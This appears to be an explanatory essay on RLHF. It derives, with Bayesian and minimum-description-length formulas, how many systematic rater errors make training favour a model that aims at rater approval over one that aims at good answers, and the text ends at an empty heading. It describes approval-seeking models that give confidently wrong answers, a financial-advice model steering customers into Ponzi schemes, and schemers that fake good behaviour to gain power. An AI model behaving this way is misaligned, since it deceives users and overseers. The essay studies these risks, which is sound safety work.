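# How many systematic rater errors it takes for training to favour approval over goodness

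## Approval, goodness and the errors that tell them apart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements. Raters compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they choose. Developers use the method because many qualities they want, such as a helpful manner or a suitable tone, are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise. The ratings stand in for quality, but raters sometimes misjudge it, so a model trained on their choices could come to aim either at good responses or at responses that raters approve of.

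### How preference training works

The process starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the three stages that usually follow. Developers first train the model on example responses of the kind they want. Next they have it write two or more responses to each prompt, ask a rater which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model is a second network, often a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single score. The standard fitting rule, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

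$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would not change any probability. Fitting means adjusting the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the model that produces the responses, so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model is imperfect and a policy that moves too far can produce responses that exploit the reward model's flaws. Companies usually go through the stages more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a continuing process in which developers keep revising the comparisons and the reward model, and in which the judges include language models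 with their own biases.

After the example responses, everything the process takes in about which answer is better arrives through a rater's choice.

### Two targets and the pairs that separate them

The goodness target is the hypothesis that the trained model aims for the response that is actually better, as the developers intended. The approval target is the hypothesis that it aims for the response raters would prefer, even when they are mistaken.

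Most comparisons do not distinguish a model that aims for approval from one that aims for goodness. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, a former president. Another correctly named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, and a model with either aim would favour it too.

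*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a trivia game in which players saw one answer at a time from an AI helper and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the question was the capital of Vanuatu, the helper sometimes confidently gave the wrong answer, Luganville, and sometimes suggested the right one, Port Vila, but expressed uncertainty. The players were unlikely to know the capitals themselves, and they relied on confident wrong answers 73% of the time on average. When other participants saw only the opening words of an answer, and those words expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look the answer up.

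The game measured reliance, whereas in preference training raters choose between two answers. Still, a rater who sees both Vanuatu answers side by side, does not know the capital and does not check will probably pick Luganville. The goodness target favours Port Vila here, while the approval target favours Luganville. A comparison like this, where the two targets favour different responses, is called a conflict pair.

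Marking down hesitant answers is often sensible. In tests of language models, *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, so a rater with no other information would do better to trust the unhedged answer. But 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, so the habit has many chances to fail. Raters' shortcuts tend to favour the better answer, which is roughly why approval and goodness agree so often. Conflict pairs come from the cases where a shortcut fails.

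### Systematic and random errors

Not every rater mistake creates a conflict pair. In *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a person teaching an AI what a strawberry is by pressing a button whenever one sits on a pedestal. Once, she slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on display. Another time, a strawberry-shaped fake fools her. The slip is a random error, which neither target predicts. The fake produces a systematic error, because anyone who knew what the object looked like and how people recognise strawberries could have predicted the button press.

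The same distinction applies to comparisons of text:

| Comparison | Goodness target favours | Approval target favours | Rater picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma, stated flatly, against Ramaphosa, with a caveat | Ramaphosa | Ramaphosa | Ramaphosa |
| Luganville, confident, against Port Vila, hesitant | Port Vila | Luganville | Luganville |
| Zuma against Ramaphosa, with a slip of the finger | Ramaphosa | Ramaphosa | Zuma |

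Whether an error counts as random depends on what the learner can observe. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that could see the control-room floor could learn that banana peels tend to accompany odd button presses. Even an error caused by slipping on a peel would then favour a model of the labelling process over a model of strawberries. Preference datasets rarely include that kind of information. They contain prompts, responses and choices, sometimes with a time or a rater's identifier, and none of these would let a learner predict a slip of the finger.

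Random errors also tend to cancel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If the shifts are independent and scatter evenly around a stable preference, a larger dataset reduces their effect. If they persistently push choices in one direction, averaging doesn't remove them and the reward model can learn them, even when no rater influences another. The paper proposes to test the hypothesis that stress does this to real raters, but averaging would fail to remove any lasting bias, whatever its cause.

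Confident wording is a better-documented source of such a bias. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. As a check, the researchers carefully annotated a subset of the responses themselves, though they concede that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. This makes the Vanuatu mistake look more like a common tendency that a learner could pick up than one person's quirk.

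In *AGI Ruin*, a list of obstacles to safe AI on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Yudkowsky calls rater errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable". Compactness matters as much as predictability because, if a few short rules cover most of the errors, a model that already represents good answers needs little extra information to represent approved ones.

Some ratings are hard to classify in this scheme. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement is mostly random error when raters share an understanding of the question, hold stable views and use a form that does not distort their answers. Often one of these conditions fails. A rater with no opinion still has to choose a response, and may do so based on the order of the responses or their surface wording, which makes the choice predictable rather than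 random. Another rater may take "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive when the developers meant informative, without having made a slip or overlooked a fact. Counting errors against the goodness target requires a settled meaning of "better", which is easier to reach for factual questions than for questions of tone or politics.

### Where raters cannot check

Approval and goodness can favour different responses when raters cannot judge the results of a task, so it matters which target training has produced. In a guest post on the blog *Cold Takes*, Ajeya Cotra compares developers to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The applicants include Saints, who want what is best for the child, and Sycophants, who want to please the child in the short term. Both can do well at interview because the person assessing them is only eight.

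One of Cotra's examples is a model that gives financial advice and earns approval when its customers appear to make money. If it aims at approval, it may put them into Ponzi schemes, whose reported returns look excellent until the money disappears. A rater who could audit the scheme would mark the advice down, and aiming at approval would again lead to the same advice as aiming at goodness. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on how training shapes AI motivations, makes the general point that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

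A model may aim at neither goodness nor approval. Cotra's applicants also include Schemers, who behave well only to get the job and then pursue plans of their own. The essay on motivations adds "kludges", collections of habits that happened to score well in training and serve no single aim. Goodness and approval can still be compared, because the ratio of their probabilities does not depend on how much probability the other hypotheses take up. But evidence against goodness is not automatically evidence that a model aims at approval.

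### Representing a concept and aiming at it

A model represents a concept when it encodes the concept internally in a form it can use, for instance to predict what people will write about it. A model aims at a concept when the concept guides which response it produces. A model could represent both the true capital of Vanuatu and the capital a hurried rater would accept, and its aim would determine which one it gave.

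Research on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents, makes the same distinction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The paper also cites studies in which signals inside a model indicated whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading. Finding the truth represented inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model aims to report it.

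In the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, one participant expects an advanced AI to form a concept of human happiness close to our own without any labelled examples, but still expects training on ratings to make it aim at the ratings. This is because aiming at ratings earns more reward wherever happiness and high ratings differ in training. The other participant objects that a model early in training may have no detailed picture of the rating process, while a simple idea such as not hurting people is already learnable and could become its aim first. Both arguments have force, but the first is about how well each target fits the data, and the second is about how easily training can find each target.

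The participants in the dialogue also consider raters who know everything. Such raters would never make a mistake, so the two targets would agree on every training example and the ratings would fit both equally well. Other factors would determine which one training favours, and the participants suggest a preference for simplicity as one of them.

### Priors, likelihoods and bits

Bayesian reasoning combines fit and simplicity in a single measure. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone sees the data. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis shows how the hypotheses compare given the data.

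Description length expresses the same calculation in bits. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) gives the cost of a hypothesis $h$ and of examples $E$ as

$$C(h) = -\log_2 P(h), \qquad C(E \mid h) = -\log_2 P(E \mid h)$$

and prefers the hypothesis with the smallest sum. Each extra bit in the first term halves the prior probability, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to specify starts out 1,024 times less probable. The second term measures fit, and it shrinks as the hypothesis makes the observed data more probable. A costlier hypothesis can still win, but as *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) explains, it must save correspondingly more bits on the data.

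Suppose, for illustration, that each target assigns an 80% probability to the rater choosing the response it favours. In the conflict pair, where the rater picks Luganville, the loss is 0.32 bits under the approval target and 2.32 bits under the goodness target, a difference of two bits in favour of approval. In the ordinary comparison, where the rater picks Ramaphosa, the loss is 0.32 bits under both. In the random error, where the rater accidentally picks Zuma, it is 2.32 bits under both. Only the conflict pair therefore changes the balance between the two targets.

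The evidence for approval has to be weighed against the prior, meaning the number of bits needed to specify each target given what the pretrained model already represents. Approval may well need more bits, since it seems to require some account of how raters go wrong as well as an account of what is good. The break-even count is the number of conflict pairs at which the evidence for approval equals that difference in bits.

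The calculation is useful only to the extent that training a neural network resembles Bayesian inference, though the two are not the same. Harris and colleagues write in similar terms that developers might hope feedback comes so close to human values that the simplest fit to it is the behaviour they intended, without the raters' errors. They worry that systematic errors work against this hope, because a simple but unwanted rule, such as agreeing with the user, can account for a great many of them at once. The question is how many systematic errors a set of comparisons must contain before training favours a model that aims at approval over one that aims at goodness.

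## How to calculate the break-even number of errors

The calculation tracks the odds of approval over goodness, meaning the probability of the approval target divided by the probability of the goodness target. Before training, these odds depend only on the prior. Each rater's choice, or label, can then move them. The rule for updating odds, as MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, sets it out, is to multiply the earlier odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the data. With $A$ for approval, $G$ for goodness and $D$ for all the labels:

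$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(G \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid G)}$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition and puts everything in bits. One bit doubles the odds.

The prior term becomes minus the cost gap. If approval takes $\Delta$ more bits to specify than goodness, it starts out $2^{\Delta}$ times less probable. The data term splits into one piece per comparison, provided the labels are independent of each other once the target is given. Then the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the single labels, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

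$$\log_2 \frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(G \mid D)} = -\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, G)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt with its two responses, $y_i$ is the response the rater picked, and $n$ is the number of comparisons. Approval is more probable than goodness when the total is above zero.

In one of MacKay's examples, the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 fits both the rule "add 4" and a contrived cubic formula with fractional coefficients. Starting from equal priors, those four numbers favour "add 4" by about forty million to one, or about 25 bits, because the cubic family could have produced so many other sequences. If approval takes 1,000 more bits to specify than goodness, the initial odds against it are roughly $10^{301}$ to one, but a dataset with thousands of informative labels can overturn them.

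### The same sum as a message length

This total also follows from the minimum description length principle, which comes from data compression. In *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), Rissanen observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations depends on the assumed model, and proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. In *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length* (1983), he used the same idea to choose a model's structure and number of parameters, as well as the parameters' values.

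*A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald) sets out the simplest version, which compares hypotheses by the total length of a two-part message. The first part describes the hypothesis, and the second describes the data with its help. For labelled data, the second part covers only the labels, as in *Does Compression Imply Generalization*. With preference data, the receiver already has every prompt and both responses, so the second part only has to convey which response each rater picked. The approval target makes the first part $\Delta$ bits longer, so to be favoured it must shorten the second part by more than $\Delta$ bits. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) points out that this criterion is formally equivalent to Bayesian model comparison when the Bayesian's own probabilities set the code lengths, so the two methods give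 the same result here.

Grünwald and Roos also mention that someone comparing only a few models can give them equal prior weight. That would remove the gap in description length between the two targets, and the first label that favoured approval would put it ahead. The gap exists because training searches an enormous space of functions rather than choosing between two, and a target's description length reflects how much of that space the learner has to rule out to reach it.

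Approval may also have adjustable parts, such as how strongly raters favour confidence or length, and it would be easy to penalise these twice. MacKay shows that Bayesian comparison penalises adjustable parts even when the priors are equal. In one example, a tree trunk hides the middle of what could be one box or two boxes of matching height and colour. The two-box theory requires more quantities to have exactly the right values, which makes it about 1,000 times less probable than the one-box theory. MacKay adds that this penalty is almost identical to the number of bits needed to state the quantities at a sensible precision. The calculation below therefore puts the whole penalty into $\Delta$ and treats each target's predictions as fixed.

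### What one comparison contributes

A target specifies which response it favours, but the calculation needs probabilities. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford describe a common way to turn a hypothesis's answers into probabilities, which is to assume that the label differs from the hypothesis's answer with the same fixed probability for every input. We call this probability the slip rate, $e$, and assume that it is below one half and the same for both targets.

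In an agreed pair, both targets favour the same response, so they assign the same probability to the rater's choice, $1-e$ if the rater chose that response and $e$ if not. The ratio of the two targets' probabilities is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so both of the earlier Ramaphosa and Zuma comparisons add zero to the sum.

In a conflict pair, the ratio is $(1-e)/e$ when the rater picks the response that approval favours, and the inverse when the rater picks the better one. A label for Luganville therefore adds

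$$w = \log_2 \frac{1-e}{e}$$

bits to the log-odds of approval, and a label for Port Vila subtracts the same amount. Grünwald and Langford derive the same weight, in natural logarithms, as the price of each additional error a classifier makes. With a slip rate of 20%, $w$ is the two bits of the earlier illustration. It is about 1.58 bits at 25% and 6.63 bits at 1%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the gap between the two scores, so the weight $w$ is that gap converted into bits. A gap of 1.1 points between a reward model's scores for two responses implies a slip rate of 25%, and a gap of 4.6 points implies 1%.

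### The break-even formula

Raters do not follow their usual tendencies every time. Someone who normally trusts the confident answer may happen to know the capital of Vanuatu. Let $k$ be the number of conflict pairs and $q$ the share of them in which the label follows approval. Then $qk$ labels add $w$ bits each and $(1-q)k$ labels subtract $w$ bits each, which leaves $(2q-1)\,k\,w$ bits in favour of approval. Setting this equal to the cost gap gives the break-even count:

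$$k^{*} = \frac{\Delta}{(2q-1)\,\log_2 \frac{1-e}{e}}$$

The slip rate $e$ is the predicted rate at which raters depart from the response a target favours, while $q$ is the share of conflict pairs on which raters actually chose the response the approval target favours. If the approval target describes raters accurately and they slip as often on conflict pairs as elsewhere, then $q = 1-e$. If it describes them badly, $q$ is lower and the break-even number of conflict pairs rises quickly. With a gap of 1,000 bits and a slip rate of 25%, breaking even takes 1,262 conflict pairs when $q$ is 75%, 3,155 when $q$ is 60% and 31,547 when $q$ is 51%.

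At $q = 50\%$, conflict pairs carry no net evidence, and below that they favour goodness, so approval could not catch up with goodness however many there were. Approval can catch up only if it predicts rater mistakes better than chance.

The formula assumes a positive gap, meaning that approval takes more bits to specify than goodness, but this is open to dispute. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, a post about a similar contrast between giving true answers and predicting human ones, uses illustrative figures of 10,000 bits for honest answers and 1,000 for predicted ones. Applied here, those figures make the gap −9,000 bits, so training would favour approval from the start. Developers would then have to supply the evidence for goodness with carefully labelled conflict pairs. With a slip rate of 1% and 99% of those pairs labelled correctly, they would need about 1,385 pairs.

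### A worked example

This example assumes a dataset of 100,000 comparisons and a cost gap of 1,000 bits. These figures and the slip rates are illustrative. In the first version, raters are noisy, with $e = 0.25$ and $q = 0.75$. Each conflict pair then contributes an average of $0.5 \times 1.58$, or about 0.79 bits, so break-even is about 1,262 conflict pairs, or 1.3% of the dataset.

The message lengths at that point look like this, in bits:

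| Part of the message | Approval | Goodness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of specifying the target | 1,000 | 0 |
| Labels of 98,738 agreed pairs | 80,104 | 80,104 |
| Labels of 1,262 conflict pairs | 1,024 | 2,024 |
| Total | 82,128 | 82,128 |

Most of the message describes noise that neither target can predict. The agreed pairs include nearly 24,700 random errors, which don't affect the comparison. The conflict pairs include about 947 systematic errors, in which the rater picked the worse response as expected, and about 315 labels in which the rater picked the better response anyway. The difference between those two counts, about 631 labels at 1.58 bits each, offsets approval's 1,000-bit handicap.

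In the second version, raters are consistent, with $e = 0.01$ and $q = 0.99$. Each conflict pair contributes about 6.5 bits, so the break-even point is about 154 pairs, or 0.15% of the dataset. About 152 of the 154 labels are systematic errors.

The switch from one target to the other is abrupt. In the noisy version, if the labels split in the expected proportion, goodness is ahead by 243 to one at ten conflict pairs below break-even, and approval is ahead by the same ratio at ten pairs above it. In a typical dataset, though, chance variation in how many raters follow their tendency moves the break-even point by about 60 pairs in either direction in the noisy version, and by two or three in the consistent version.

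The cost gap matters much more than this variation, since the break-even count is proportional to it:

| Cost gap | Noisy raters ($e = 0.25$, $q = 0.75$) | Consistent raters ($e = 0.01$, $q = 0.99$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 13 pairs (0.013%) | 2 pairs (0.002%) |
| 100 bits | 126 pairs (0.13%) | 15 pairs (0.015%) |
| 1,000 bits | 1,262 pairs (1.3%) | 154 pairs (0.15%) |
| 10,000 bits | 12,619 pairs (12.6%) | 1,539 pairs (1.5%) |

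At the top of the table, it is hard to imagine a dataset of this size for which training would still favour goodness. At the bottom, with noisy raters, systematic errors would have to be common for approval to break even. Varying the slip rate changes the break-even number by a factor of about eight, while varying the cost gap across its range changes it by a factor of 1,000. Estimating the gap to within a factor of ten would therefore be more useful than knowing the exact slip rate.

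### Why random errors protect the cheaper target

A random error in an agreed pair favours neither target, but the rate of these slips affects how strongly other labels count as evidence. When raters often slip, a label that goes against a target is weak evidence against it, because the label could easily be another slip. A rater's choice of Luganville can then be explained as noise under the goodness target, but that explanation is improbable when raters almost never slip.

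Noise also affects the conflict pairs themselves. A rater who slips there picks the better response by accident, which lowers $q$. The two effects multiply. For a gap of 1,000 bits, with $q = 1-e$ throughout:

| Slip rate | Weight of one conflict label | Average evidence per conflict pair | Break-even count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.63 bits | 6.50 bits | 154 |
| 5% | 4.25 bits | 3.82 bits | 262 |
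| 10% | 3.17 bits | 2.54 bits | 394 |
| 25% | 1.58 bits | 0.79 bits | 1,262 |
| 40% | 0.58 bits | 0.12 bits | 8,548 |

When raters are close to guessing, halving their margin over chance roughly quadruples the break-even count. At a slip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information, so the outcome depends only on the prior.

If a developer retrains its raters so that they make fewer random slips but keep the same misconceptions, the labels become more accurate overall, but it takes fewer systematic errors for training to favour approval over goodness. Cutting the slip rate from 25% to 1% lowers the break-even number from about 947 errors to about 152. More accurate labels therefore favour goodness only to the extent that they also remove systematic errors.

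The protection goes to whichever target takes less information to specify. If that were approval, noisy labels would make it harder for careful corrections to replace it.

### A count rather than a rate

The break-even formula does not include the number of comparisons, $n$. In the noisy version of the example, the targets break even at 1,262 conflict pairs whether the dataset holds 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 comparisons. Those pairs make up 12.6%, 1.3% and 0.13% of the comparisons, respectively.

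Agreed pairs contribute exactly zero to the odds of goodness over approval, because approval predicts their accurate labels as well as goodness does. If a developer adds 900,000 flawless agreed pairs to the original 100,000, the odds don't change. The extra pairs do dilute a few bad labels for some purposes, such as measuring a model's average accuracy.

This holds only if the difference in description length between the two hypotheses stays fixed as data accumulate. Grünwald sets a similar requirement for two-part messages in general, allowing almost any code for hypotheses as long as it does not change with the sample size. If it could change, one could always devise a code that gave a short description to a hypothesis that merely memorised the data. With a fixed code, the number of bits saved on the labels keeps growing while the description of the hypothesis stays the same length. Grünwald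 gives the example of two people who compress the same stream of data using different probability distributions. If one distribution gives shorter codes on average, its user's lead grows in proportion to the length of the stream. For approval and goodness, the lead grows in proportion to the number of conflict pairs.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* argues that if developers keep collecting data indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes, and do nothing to fix or ignore them, training will converge on predicting human answers, however strongly it was initially biased towards honest ones. In the formula, any finite initial bias towards honest answers only delays the crossover.

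The formula holds the slip rate fixed, but a learner would normally estimate it from the data. Grünwald and Langford show that the best-fitting rate for any hypothesis is the fraction of labels it gets wrong. The goodness target gets more labels wrong than approval does, so its fitted slip rate is a little higher, which slightly reduces the penalty for each error. In both versions of the 1,000-bit example, this reduces the evidence for approval at the calculated threshold from 1,000 bits to about 985. In the noisy version, making up the difference takes about 20 more conflict pairs.

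The correction is larger when conflict pairs make up much of the data. With a gap of 10,000 bits and noisy raters, it raises the break-even count from 12,619 to about 15,300. As agreed pairs accumulate, the two fitted slip rates converge and the count falls back towards the simple formula's result. Enlarging the dataset in this way therefore slightly favours approval over goodness.

### What the formula assumes

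The first requirement is that the labels are independent. Suppose one rater judges five near-identical prompts about Vanuatu and picks Luganville every time, so that all five labels reflect one misconception. In MacKay's general form of the sum, each label's probability depends on the labels before it. A learner that recognised the repetition would therefore give the second to fifth choices a high probability under either target, and they would add little evidence. If every conflict pair came in such groups of five, that learner might need about five times as many pairs to break even. Ordinary reward-model fitting, however, adds up the loss over comparisons as though they were independent, so it would count all five in full.

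The calculation also uses one slip rate for every comparison, although raters presumably slip more on hard questions. Treating hard comparisons as if they were easy makes approval look better supported than it is. For example, suppose raters slip 10% of the time overall but follow approval on only 60% of conflict pairs. A learner that used the 10% rate everywhere would count each conflict label as 3.17 bits of evidence and break even at about 1,577 pairs. If it used a 40% slip rate for conflict pairs, it would count each label as 0.58 bits and need about 8,548 pairs.

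Grünwald and Langford prove that a mismatch of this kind can keep a Bayesian learner from finding the best classifier, however much data it sees. In their example, the best available classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but the learner can settle on classifiers that are wrong up to about 36% of the time. The example needs infinitely many candidates, so that some bad classifier always fits the sample perfectly by luck. This failure cannot occur with only two candidates, where, given enough conflict pairs, the posterior settles on the target that predicts more of the labels correctly, which is approval whenever $q$ is above one half.

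However, a real network has far more than two hypotheses available. The formula gives the number of errors at which approval becomes more probable than goodness, but a third hypothesis could be more probable than either. For example, goodness with a few added rules for particular biases might predict many of the same errors while being simpler than approval.

The last assumption is that the learner behaves like a Bayesian, so that one bit of complexity offsets one bit of better fit. Neural network training does not enforce this ratio. If training gave each bit of complexity double weight, the noisy threshold in the example would rise from 1,262 conflict pairs to 2,524, and at half weight it would fall to 631.

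## What each target costs in the prior

The break-even count is proportional to the difference in how many bits the two targets take to specify, so using the formula requires an estimate for each target, or at least of which one takes more. Approval seems to take more bits if it is specified as an account of what is good plus the raters' mistakes. It may take fewer if it is specified as "whatever the rater picks", because the learner observes raters and that may be easier to pin down than "whatever is better".

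### A model of the rater or a dictionary

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequences whose forecasts look good. Some forecasts look good only because a thief will have taken the diamond and put a fake screen in front of the camera. The predictor's calculations must reflect the screen somehow, or the forecast would be wrong. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases people can label with confidence.

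A direct translator, which corresponds to the goodness target, and a human simulator, which corresponds to the approval target, would do equally well on those cases. To compare how probable each is under the prior, Christiano and colleagues assume that the AI and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The translator records which of the predictor's variables correspond to each human concept and reads the answer off them. The simulator works out what a person watching the forecast video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

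The translator looks simpler to specify than the simulator, possibly by a lot. It needs only definitions, while a simulator has to contain every human concept, the relationships between them, a procedure for drawing inferences, and a way of extracting what the person sees. The difference grows when the questions are narrower. A translator that only locates diamonds needs just a few definitions, but a simulator still needs most of the human model.

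Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample. If $H$ is the human model and $T_N$ is the translation out of a predictor with $N$ variables, the gap is

$$\Delta = C(H) - C(T_N)$$

The human model's complexity stays the same as $N$ grows, but the translation's may increase. If the predictor represents a room as molecules instead of rigid bodies, "a person in the room" is harder to define in its terms, and atoms or fields make it harder still. The researchers see no obvious limit to this complexity, though they concede that the physics example is unrealistic and could not continue forever. They worry more about networks whose internal concepts don't match ours at any level.

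They illustrate the comparison with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor tracks individual cells, but the inhabitants of this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and infer objects from those counts. One kind of object has five cells and moves diagonally, another has four and stays still, and a catch-all kind called "active" grows and shrinks at random until it settles into something else.

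Every question is about the probability that a certain object is at a certain place and time. The translator looks up the pattern of cells that makes up the object and adds the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain that pattern. The simulator converts the histories into block counts and computes what an inhabitant would infer from them. Everything else takes little to specify, so the comparison depends on whether the list of cell patterns takes more to specify than the inhabitants' rules about objects.

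The list is short when the objects are small. An arbitrary pattern in a 3-by-3 box takes nine bits to describe. In a 1,000-by-1,000 box it could take a million, while the rule "moves diagonally" stays the same length. As objects grow, translation can therefore end up needing the longer description, at a size that depends on how compactly the patterns can be described.

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their concepts may be close to ours, and the dictionary between them may be short. Christiano and colleagues consider this possible. But they also think large language models may do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation in human terms, and may become harder to understand as they reach and surpass human abilities. In that case, a gap that favours goodness today could shrink or reverse.

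### What pretraining has already paid for

The argument so far has assumed that the simulator must build a model of people from scratch. A pretrained language model already has one, because predicting text involves predicting the people who write it. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that an AI that already makes predictions about people can reuse that machinery to do well in training, but may need new machinery to put its own thoughts into natural language. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and the reporter are trained together. They leave it out of their main argument because simulation might need fewer bits even without it. The earlier illustrative figures of 1,000 bits for predicted answers and 10,000 for honest ones, however, do assume reuse.

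Goodness might also benefit from reuse. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Evan Hubinger compares two models that share a world model and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it. The honest model translates each question into the world model's terms and translates the conclusion back. The mimic looks for a conclusion of the form "a person asked this would answer that" and copies out the answer. On its own, the mimic's last step takes far fewer bits, because the mimic can treat the question as a string of characters without interpreting it. But a world model that includes people has to include a great deal about how they use language, and the honest model could reuse that. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that this removes the mimic's advantage.

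He also describes two situations in which it would not. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, their language is hard to extract from it. If it represents them at a higher level, biases included, the simplest way to borrow their language also copies their mistakes, so the supposedly honest model gives the mimic's answers.

Preference training may reinforce copied mistakes, because a pretrained model's concept of a good answer comes largely from people with the same weaknesses as the raters. If that concept already favours confident wording, then a seemingly easy way to train the model towards goodness also moves it partly towards approval.

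### The cost of a pointer

Once a model represents both what is better and what raters prefer, specifying a target only requires selecting one of them. Researchers call this selection a pointer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates its size in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether models might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each takes at most about a million parameters. But the model needs those concepts to understand the world whichever one it aims at, so these parameters don't affect the comparison between targets. That leaves the pointer, which specifies the concept the model aims at. A model with $2^{50}$ concepts, about a million billion, could give each its own 50-bit label,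 so an efficient pointer should average no more than 50 bits.

Carlsmith was comparing schemers with other models, but the same reasoning applies to goodness and approval. If each pointer takes between zero and 50 bits to specify, the two differ by at most 50 bits in either direction. Even if approval takes 50 bits more than goodness, about 63 conflict pairs would offset the difference with the noisy raters of the earlier example, and about eight would with the consistent ones.

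A pointer to a complex concept may not be longer than a pointer to a simple one. Carlsmith imagines a database that stores simple concepts first, with "pleasure" at location 15 and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, at location 125,355. Writing those locations takes about four bits and 17 bits, a difference of 13. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts this way, and Carlsmith doubts that the pointer analogy can support strong conclusions. He also considers that concepts which come up often in training may be easier to point to. This would help both targets, since preference training constantly involves both the quality of responses and raters' reactions.

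The size of a pointer also excludes whatever the model needs to use the concept. A model that aims at approval has to work out how a rater would react to each response it might give, and this may take additional parameters. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the extra reasoning that schemers do. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis partly because the goal is simple. Reward in preference training comes from a prediction of what raters like, so some of that simplicity may carry over to approval. All these estimates come from reasoning about what a network might do, not from measuring how many parameters a pointer takes up in a real one.

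### Whether human values are cheap to point to

In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth argues that learning human values is easier than pointing to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in the sense that it would predict everything they did, but it wouldn't identify which arrangement of molecules the values were. Wentworth calls this missing information the embedding. A molecular simulation of a forest wouldn't identify the trees either, but in many neural networks the embedding of "tree" is very simple, either a single neuron that responds to trees or a particular pattern of activity across a few neurons.

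Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that still matters at a distance. Noise drowns out any effect that the exact position of a molecule in the bark has on things far away, but the tree's presence still makes a predictable difference to them. A system with limited capacity has to rely on such summaries to predict well. Wentworth expects "human" to be a natural abstraction too, and expects people to have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

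If Wentworth is right, goodness is simple to specify, but a commenter replied that approval probably would be too. A system that predicts people well will also have concepts of what people *say* about values, probably several for different groups. If the training data record what people say, those concepts will match the labels better. Wentworth agreed, and gave this as the reason for his estimate that, even with a simple embedding, training would lead a model to use its concept of human values only 10–20% of the time, and only if the labels were too poor to reveal how people produced them.

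The commenter's reply is partly about fit, but the number of approval-like concepts also affects the prior, because their probabilities add up. If 32 such concepts each took five more bits to specify than goodness and all fitted the labels equally well, their combined prior probability would equal that of goodness. If only one fitted, the other 31 would contribute nothing, although having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them fits. Goodness may also have several versions, such as ones that weight accuracy and kindness differently, so a fair comparison has to count variants on both sides.

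### Charging for computation

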